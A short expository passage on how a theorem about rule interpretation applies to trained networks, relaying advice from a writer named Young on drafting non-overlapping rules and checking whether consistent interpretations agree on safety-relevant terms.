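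A trained network doesn't come with a list of terms, meanings and constraints, so the theorem doesn't directly describe how it interprets an instruction. Young's practical advice to write rules that overlap as little as possible, and to arrange them so that each conclusion leads directly to the next, is still reasonable. Young also suggests a stricter test of whether all consistent interpretations agree on the terms that matter for safety. If they don't, the system should ask a person which meaning is intended.
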